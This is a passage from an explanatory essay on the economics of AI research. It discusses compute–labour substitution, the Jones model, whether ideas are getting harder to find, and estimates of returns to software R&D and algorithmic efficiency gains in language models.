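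Whitfill and Wu analysed the same 27 observations in two ways. When they treated compute as the input, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. By that estimate, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use six times as much compute per researcher. When they treated experiments near the size of the latest models as the input, they found an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that labour and these experiments are nearly perfect complements.

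The difference comes from an assumption about how large a model an experiment needs. Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls to a tenth, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much compute. An experiment then costs a tenth as much as before if a small model is enough to test the idea, but ten times as much if the test needs something close to the largest models.

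In the companies' data, compute took a growing share of spending. If small experiments are good enough, compute had become cheaper and companies spent more on it, as they would if it could replace staff. If only large experiments are useful, compute had become more expensive, and it's hard to see why companies would spend more on it unless their researchers couldn't work without it.

Both assumptions are partly true of real research. Developers routinely test ideas on small models and predict how they will perform at full size, but some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions by treating the compute for one large experiment as equivalent to many small experiments. Developers' skill at making these predictions doesn't affect the estimate if it stays constant. If they have become better at it, the number of useful experiments has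 grown faster than the data show.

A statistical argument supports the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the analysis shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely. This isn't decisive, because training runs grew while compute became cheaper, and the two trends are hard to separate with so few observations. Adding another variable can even make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong in other ways.

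The data are a bigger problem, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in all years. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that experiments and other preparatory work cost about nine times as much as the final runs. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it was the same factor every year, but both estimates could be off if the true ratio changed over time.

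The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the analysis has no variation in the input it is about. Research compute is a third of training compute, which the analysis already holds constant, so only the number of staff is left to explain. An elasticity near zero therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, staff numbers hardly responded to relative prices. That could be because researchers and experiments are complements, but it could also be because companies hired whenever they had raised money.

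The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which changes the result from substitutes to weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they get 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. The staff figures include employees who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

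Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better evidence. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare what they discover, though this would be expensive. Using AI systems in place of the extra staff would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both together, that would be evidence that researchers and compute are complements.

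## Why discoveries may get harder as a field advances

Leading AI companies have recently increased their research effort about threefold a year. If every discovery were as easy as the last, progress would speed up just as much. Many economists and some AI researchers expect a smaller speedup, because they think discoveries get harder as a field advances.

### The complexity brake and diminishing returns

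In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a technological singularity for about 2045. A singularity is a point at which machines can redesign themselves and their intelligence starts to grow explosively. AI Impacts' summary of the article, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software needed for a singularity: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create something equivalent from scratch.

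Allen and Greaves doubted that scientists would understand the brain in time because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated.

AI researchers have largely got around this obstacle. They built today's language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. But AI research could itself become harder as it advances, as Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He observed that most AI systems had shown diminishing returns, with many easy gains at the start and great difficulties afterwards. He thought this helped explain why many early AI researchers had been so overoptimistic.

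Walsh also pointed out that a machine could keep improving itself forever without ever passing a certain level. If its ability rises from 100 to 150, then to 175, then to 187.5, with each gain half as large as the one before, it will never reach 200. Walsh still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but not through runaway self-improvement.

The outcome in this example depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain were nine-tenths as large as the last, the machine's ability would approach 600. If the gains were 50, 50/2, 50/3, 50/4 and so on, its ability would grow without limit.

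Walsh gave no measurements of how fast gains shrink in AI, but wrote that progress in machine-learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy. Progress has been rapid since then. The compute needed to match GPT-2, for example, has fallen 700-fold since 2019. But research effort also grew enormously in those years, so discoveries may still have become harder.

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that separates the effect of more research from the effect of rising difficulty. A common version is:

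growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it improves each year. S is research effort. The constant α (alpha) sets the overall scale and depends on the field and the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research effort at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

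The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder percentage gains become as the technology advances. If β is 0, they never become harder, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If β is 1, the same researchers make percentage gains half as fast once the technology is twice as good. In the imaginary field where every million dollars added one point, λ and β are both 1.

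For the technology to improve by a steady percentage each year, the right-hand side of the formula has to stay constant. Growing effort raises it at λ times the growth rate of S, while advancing technology lowers it at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel out when:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S

Dividing by β gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S = r × growth rate of S

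The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. In a field with an r of 1.5, research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year produces technology that improves by about 15 per cent a year. If effort stops growing, the yearly percentage improvement falls towards zero, but the technology keeps improving without reaching a ceiling, unlike in Walsh's example. With a β of 0.5 and constant effort, it eventually improves with the square of time, so it becomes about four times as good whenever the elapsed time doubles.

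A one-time doubling of effort, on top of any growth already under way, immediately multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The technology then becomes better than it would have been, which makes each further percentage gain harder. The pace returns to normal once the added difficulty cancels out the added effort. At that point A^β is 2^λ times as high as it would have been, so A is 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as high. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, progress is at first 68 per cent faster. Eventually the technology is 2.8 times as good as it would have been, but it improves at the same percentage rate as it would have without the doubling.

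We can also express this lead in time. If effort was already growing steadily, doubling it once puts it ahead by the time it normally takes to double, and the technology eventually gets ahead by the same amount of time. If effort triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so a one-time doubling puts the field about that far ahead in the long run, whatever the value of r.

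### Four reasons why research gets harder

**Researchers take the easy ideas first.** If a laboratory could cut its training costs by 30 per cent with a week's work, or by 2 per cent with a year's work, it would do the week's work first. In the Jones model, this raises β. Funders can do little about it, because cutting a budget doesn't bring back the easy ideas.

**Researchers duplicate each other's work.** If 10 teams each pick one of 20 equally promising ideas at random, they will test about 8 different ideas on average. Twenty teams will test about 13, so doubling the teams raises the number of ideas tested by only 60 per cent. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.7.

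Duplication depends on how many people are searching at once, so it would fall immediately if the field shrank. It also falls when teams tell each other what they have tried, which AI companies now do less than before. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. They also cite work suggesting that λ could exceed 1 if researchers learn enough from one another.

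**Each researcher has more to learn.** Newcomers must learn what others discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones, another economist, showed in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. Longer training leaves fewer years for research, and specialists need larger teams to cover the same range of subjects. This also raises β, but better teaching or tools can reduce the problem. AI systems that can read a whole literature might reduce it a great deal.

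AI papers show some of the same signs. In a sample of 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, the average number of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Both rose faster among 1,422 prominent papers that researchers posted online without waiting for a journal. But this is weak evidence that AI research requires more knowledge, because search engines make references easier to find and pressure to publish gives researchers a reason to put their names on each other's papers. The ages at which AI researchers make their first important contribution would be more informative, but the sample doesn't include them.

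**Researchers crowd onto one approach.** Ten thousand people working on language models explore fewer than ten thousand directions. Even if every team solves a different problem, they can all be working within the same approach while nobody works on the alternatives. This may only slow progress later, when the approach stops improving and the field has few other ideas to build on. The Jones model leaves this out because S measures how much research people do, not which approaches they pursue.

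### Eighteen times as many researchers for Moore's Law

Bloom and colleagues measure how fast research gets harder using research productivity, which they define as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. If discoveries stayed equally hard, this ratio would be constant.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For companies such as IBM and Toshiba, which also make many other products, it uses patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. It then divides the total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have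 paid for.

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on computer chips rose by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research give a factor of between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347, but that is misleading because Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

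Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Among the listed American companies they studied, research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent. But it rose on one of two measures for cotton, and for two categories of cancer it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. Discoveries may therefore become easier in a young field before they become harder.

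The table below gives estimates of β from the study's 2017 working version. The last two columns follow from the Jones model with λ = 1. A smaller λ would reduce β by about the same proportion, so r would hardly change.

| What improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Eventual effect of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | × 32 |
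| Sales of listed US companies, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | × 1.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | × 1.2 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 | × 1.1–1.2 |

Chips have by far the highest returns in the table, despite the eighteenfold increase. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times, while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times. Research productivity fell so quickly because the industry rapidly expanded its research, which used up the easier improvements sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry kept expanding its research because demand for better chips was so strong.

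Comparisons between rows also depend on how progress is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is a much smaller achievement than doubling the productivity of an entire economy. In AI, too, r can differ between algorithmic efficiency and other measures of progress.

The study's method would need adjusting for AI companies, which spend more on compute than on staff. Dividing their budgets by researchers' pay ignores the falling price of compute, so it would understate the growth in their research effort and make their research productivity look better than it was.

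### Objections to Bloom and colleagues

Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, not ideas, and acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that this choice determines the result. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but on the same data it rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

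Guzey and colleagues also say the study is inconsistent. It measures growth in crop yields in percentages, even though yields rose by a roughly constant amount each year. But for medicine, it counts years of life saved, on the grounds that life expectancy usually rises by a constant amount.

The two results for chips are consistent. In the Jones model, when λ is 1, the absolute improvement per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below 1, this rises as the technology advances, even though the percentage improvement per researcher falls. With a β of 0.2, a millionfold increase in transistors makes each researcher's yearly contribution about 63,000 times as large in transistors but about one-sixteenth as large in percentage terms. Earlier discoveries helped later researchers a great deal, but not enough to sustain exponential growth without more researchers.

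Percentage improvements are the better measure for deciding whether AI companies can sustain their pace with a constant research effort. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result halves the cost of getting it, however efficient training already was. But we can't use percentage improvements to determine whether researchers are having fewer good ideas.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measured ideas more directly, using US patents linked to census records on all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. This ratio fell only among listed companies, whose share of patenting had declined.

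They also found that the elasticity of a company's patents with respect to its own research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A company that doubled its research spending would have gained about 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and about 39 per cent more at the end. That is still far from doubling its patents, but the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if ideas were getting harder to find.

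The patents don't seem to have become more trivial either. Fort and colleagues separately counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to the magazine Asterisk, companies now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. But Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the ones left out may matter most for growth. This limitation is especially serious in AI because companies in the field are secretive.

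If companies have as many ideas as before, something else must explain why growth hasn't risen with research. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, propose that research results now go out of date sooner. In census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, the return on an extra dollar of research rose sharply. But rivals' research also became more effective, so each company's discoveries lost value faster. A company that adds $10 million of useful knowledge a year can maintain a stock of $100 million if a tenth of it becomes obsolete each year, but only $50 million if a fifth does.

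A leading AI model may keep its lead for only a few months. A company may well then earn a good return on a new method while the field gains much less, because the field gains only the improvement over the method it replaces.

Asterisk attributes more of the slowdown to markets. A better seed doesn't raise average crop yields if farmers don't buy it. The article cites research finding that individual American companies' productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones. This may explain part of the slowdown in the whole economy, but it doesn't explain Moore's Law well, because the number of transistors on the latest chips doesn't depend much on which company sells the most. Algorithmic efficiency is a similarly technical measure.

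An essay on the same dispute, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating faster. The engine might be losing power at high speed, or the car might be climbing a hill or driving on a rougher road. Many combinations of λ, β and the link between technology and output fit the data equally well. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention two other possible causes. Companies may do more research just to defend their market position, and cuts in basic research relative to the size of the economy may have made other research less productive.

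What policy can achieve depends on who is right. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, points out that large numbers of AI researchers would be the right remedy if the problem were low output per researcher. They would help less if companies were already failing to turn good ideas into growth.

A new technology can also open up easy gains after an old one has run out of them. Guzey and colleagues note that someone studying computing a century ago would have measured progress in mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues checked for this by treating all economic growth as the result of new products. Research productivity in the whole economy had still fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, so new products had not made up for the rising difficulty. But an average for the whole economy is weak evidence about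 a single field. AI has moved from hand-written rules to neural networks and then to transformers, and an estimate of r from one of these periods could miss the gains from the next change.

### Is AI research using up its ideas?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They found that new approaches in AI brought waves of new ideas, but that later waves ended in a steeper decline, which they attribute to crowding.

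Lu and colleagues first measured how concentrated researchers' attention was. They used a program to pick the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, then calculated how unevenly papers were spread across these keywords each year. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Citations also became more concentrated.

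AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent over the same years. Lu and colleagues also tracked 919,000 moves between three broad areas (AI, computer systems and theory) and found that 54 per cent ended in AI. By their own definition, the chance of switching to AI peaks almost 32 years after a researcher's first publication, when most researchers are in their fifties, although they describe the people most likely to switch as mid-career.

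To study whether ideas were running out, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time this happens, and dead after three years in a row below the threshold. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and again after the transformer. It declined after each jump.

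Lu and colleagues then fitted a curve to the number of living nouns in each period. The curve rises towards a ceiling and can later fall. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. They see signs of another downturn since large language models took over in 2022, but consider this period too short for a firm conclusion.

Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before 2014, so the method behind the transformer wouldn't count as a new idea when researchers invented it. The name of a minor dataset would count as one if ten papers mentioned it two years in a row. Lu and colleagues got similar results with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on how a program extracts the words, but they don't show that the words represent ideas.

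The steeper decline after the transformer could also come partly from the data ending in 2025. No noun can qualify as established that year, because that would require papers from 2026. Unless the study leaves out 2025, every noun that missed the threshold in 2023 and 2024 automatically counts as dead in 2025. Companies have also become more secretive since 2022, and researchers who use language models to write their abstracts may choose the same words. Both changes could have a similar effect on the results.

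The comparison between periods is also statistically weak, because the curve has six adjustable parameters and the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, contains at most six yearly values. A curve that flexible can fit six points closely almost regardless of what happened, so the labels "modest" and "severe" are not reliable.

Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. The number of new nouns rose sharply as an improved form of electron microscopy spread in the 2010s, and rose again, less sharply, after AlphaFold first appeared in 2018. Universities developed much of the microscopy, so the pattern isn't limited to fields that companies dominate. But AlphaFold increased the number of living nouns much more than the number of new ones, apparently by reviving stalled research, so a breakthrough can also restore some of a field's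 variety.

The evidence that researchers' attention narrowed is stronger than the evidence that ideas ran out, and narrower attention hasn't prevented rapid progress so far. Most of the fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 came while the field was converging on transformers. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, but worry that it leaves too few alternatives for building a successor to transformers.

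They also warn that conferences may be making this worse by requiring people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation of 100 scientists, this rule gave the five most prolific more influence, and the accepted papers moved closer to their tastes. But the simulation assumes that reviewers penalise a mismatch with their taste 7.5 times as heavily as a lack of quality, and much of the result follows from that assumption.

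Neural network research survived for decades partly on small grants, which gives some support to the broader concern. Small programmes for today's neglected approaches would be cheap insurance. A hundred of them, at a million dollars a year each, would cost about half a per cent of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. Most would probably fail, and they could test their ideas only on small models.

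## Measured returns to research effort in AI software

A company can use an estimate of r, the returns to research, to predict how much better its models would become if it doubled its research budget, because doubling research effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Counts of patents or nouns can't be used this way. Published estimates of r for different kinds of software range from slightly below 1 to above 3, and those for language models depend heavily on what researchers count.

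### Dividing one growth rate by another

Estimating r requires a measure of output and a measure of input. The output is usually a measure of efficiency, such as algorithmic efficiency. The input might be the number of people publishing on a subject, the number of tests they run, or a company's staff and compute combined. In the Jones model, if both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input.

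Cunningham and colleagues calculate r for language models by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year. Growth rates must be in logarithms, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency had grown ninefold a year with the same growth in effort, r would be ln 9 / ln 3, or 2. When r is 1, a company that doubles its research budget at unchanged prices will eventually need half as much compute for the same result as it otherwise would have.

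The two figures in this calculation come from different periods. The yearly tripling of efficiency is an estimate for 2012 to 2023, while the yearly tripling of effort mostly reflects how fast companies added staff and chips after 2022. If effort only doubled each year from 2012 to 2023, r would be about 1.6.

Dividing growth rates also assumes that research causes the progress. Any two rising curves have a ratio, even if neither affects the other. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this assumption on the American data that Bloom and colleagues used. By the usual statistical standards, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations were only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. Studies of sudden changes in research budgets give better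 evidence that research matters, but they don't measure r for AI.

### Chess and four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues made the first broad attempt to estimate r for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have published its improvements since 2013. The developers know how much Stockfish's chess rating rises when it gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on the system that developers use to check whether a proposed change makes the program stronger.

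Testing of Stockfish grew by 23 per cent a year and its efficiency by 55 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones formula to 255 measurements, they got an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the amount of testing would eventually make Stockfish more efficient than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 5.3 using the simple ratio or 1.8 using the fitted r, which is the better estimate.

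The simple ratio is reliable only once a field has settled into steady growth. The fitted formula implies that testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. Stockfish's developers were probably still finding the easier gains. The same could be true of language models, for which Cunningham and colleagues had only the simple ratio.

The Stockfish data contain evidence that more testing speeds up progress. The fitted λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests raises the pace immediately, by about 31 per cent. However, developers may also run more tests when they have more promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

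They had much less data on four other fields:

- Computer vision is software that recognises what is in images.
- Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and the measure here is how many attempts it needs.
- SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.
- Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops.

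For each of these, Erdil and colleagues compared a single average rate of efficiency growth with the number of authors publishing on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and calculated how far the data narrowed it.

| Field | r | 90 per cent range | Eventual effect of doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | × 1.8 |
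| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 | × 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 | × 3.0 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | × 12 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 | × 2.1 |
| US economy | 0.25–0.32 | – | × 1.2 |

The last column assumes constant prices, and the range for Stockfish follows from its standard error. The lower figure for the US economy is Erdil and colleagues' own estimate, and the higher one comes from Bloom and colleagues.

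The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, is also one of the least trustworthy. Erdil and colleagues inferred the solvers' efficiency gains instead of measuring them directly. They combined a study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision but took more than six years to double in linear programming. However, the estimates imply that the number of authors grew by something like 90 per cent a year in computer vision and only 7 or 8 per cent in linear programming. Relative to the growth in effort, the two fields did about equally well.

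In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the results, the three researchers put more weight on Stockfish than on the other fields. They also warn that research might achieve less if computers stopped getting better, because software has historically improved alongside hardware. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI would affect the economy, uses the estimates less cautiously. It assumes that the returns to software research are about 1.25 and bases one of its default settings on that number, though it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the setting.

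### From threefold to tenfold gains a year

Anson Ho and co-authors published the first widely used estimate of algorithmic progress in language models in 2024. They compared hundreds of models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Two estimates from 2025 are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold from a study of the falling price of open models.

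Other recent estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Ho in February 2026, lists a 2025 analysis with a median of sixteenfold a year. The team behind the Epoch Capabilities Index got sixfold with its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold with two others. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, Ho's includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

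The simplest way to measure these gains is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. Usually only a few models qualify, which can produce absurd results. If developers repeated the fivefold saving between Grok 4 and GPT-5 every month for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 244 million.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, but this requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. Better statistical methods can't fully solve the problem, because companies have disclosed little about how much compute they use.

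Some measured efficiency gains also leave out part of the compute they depend on. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability and needed 3 per cent as much compute to train. That thirtyfold gain excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with existing models, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the most capable models can improve.

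If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, r is 2.1, and doubling effort would eventually make training more than four times as efficient. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs aren't very different.

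### Better data

Much of the gain may come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using combinations of seven published recipes for building a language model and seven public collections of text, all from between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

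Together, however, the newest data and recipe were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would suggest. Efficiency therefore grew 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and co-authors had estimated. Patel and a co-author attribute the difference partly to the small size of their models and to their choice of questions. They also think the work on model design should not be dismissed. Many design changes mattered because they let developers train much larger models without the training breaking down.

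Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages. Developers can filter that archive only so well, so these gains may run out unless artificial data or new sources replace them. But testing ways to filter text is fairly routine work, and AI systems may be able to do a lot of it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which discoveries had reduced the compute needed for training. Ho and co-authors' work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. All the improvements they tested, including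 the switch to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the gain implied by Ho and co-authors' work.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time, at different sizes. They found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend continued up to the compute used for leading models in 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold.

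Another discovery that mattered more at large scale was how to divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put too much into size, and Google DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. The two rules give similar results for small models, but by 2023 the correction improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7.

In total, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. The transformer accounts for about eight and a half doublings, the corrected rule for nearly two, and everything else they counted for less than one and a half. Almost all of the measured progress therefore came from two discoveries, which became more valuable as companies trained larger models.

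The large numbers come from a long extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and leading models in 2023 used tens of thousands of times more compute than any of the experiments. An error in the LSTM trend would change the total a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years working out how to train large ones, as they did with transformers. But the same two discoveries still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends a quarter larger or smaller.

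Scale can't explain all the progress either. Ho points out that models improved a great deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely reason for that improvement.

### What scale does to estimates of r

If an old discovery saves more compute as models grow, efficiency appears to rise even when researchers find nothing new. The usual calculation counts that rise as a result of research effort, which makes r too high. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that use the same modern design and differ only in training compute. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient.

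The table below shows how much r depends on the choice of efficiency estimate. Every value of r assumes that research effort tripled each year, which may overstate its growth before 2022.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Eventual effect of doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2012–2023 | at most 1.5-fold | 0.4 | × 1.3 |
| Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 0.4 | × 1.3 |
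| Extrapolation to the largest models of 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.7 | × 1.6 |
| Compute needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 0.9 | × 1.8 |
| Ho and co-authors' 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | × 2.0 |
| Main estimate by the index's creators, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.6 | × 3.1 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 | × 4.3 |

A university group that trains only small models should expect returns closer to the top of the table, at least from the kinds of discoveries made so far. A company that keeps increasing its training compute can expect more, but part of its gain is a return on that compute. A company that doubled its research staff but stopped enlarging its models might gain less than it expected.

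If a method's advantage appears only in large models, a laboratory with few chips may test the method, see little benefit and abandon it. Limited compute could therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as reduce the benefit from old ones.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models but offer another possible reason for it. Developers' compute was growing so quickly that they had no incentive to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, they might look for such methods and find some. In that case, past data would understate what research could achieve without more compute. No leading company has had to work with a fixed amount of compute for long, so there is no direct evidence for this yet.

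Ho thinks faster efficiency growth raises estimates of r and the role of scale lowers them, but isn't sure which effect is larger.

### What the data leave out

In November 2025, Epoch AI published a critique by Ho and Whitfill, who argued that the data behind these estimates were weaker than most people realised. Their first objection is that the measures of research effort are incomplete. Counting papers about language leaves out discoveries from other fields. Transformers, for instance, use residual connections, a way of passing information past some of a network's layers, which researchers had developed for image recognition. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly than in companies. Including university research would therefore lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

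Estimates of r for language models depend on how research input is measured. When Ho and Whitfill counted papers, their central estimate was above 1 and higher than for computer vision. Their figures gave about 0.96 when they instead used OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022.

Leaving out inputs can also make r look too high. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had yearly revenue of more than $1 billion by 2025. If better data explain much of the progress, this spending should count as research effort. An estimate based only on staff and chips would attribute the gains from data to those two inputs.

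The output data are no better. For language models, researchers mostly have an average growth rate over several years, so they have to assume that progress was steady. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may have sped up progress, but an average would hide both a speedup and a slowdown.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, take a different approach. Instead of estimating r, they ask how computing power and researchers combine to produce each year's results:

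output = productivity × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

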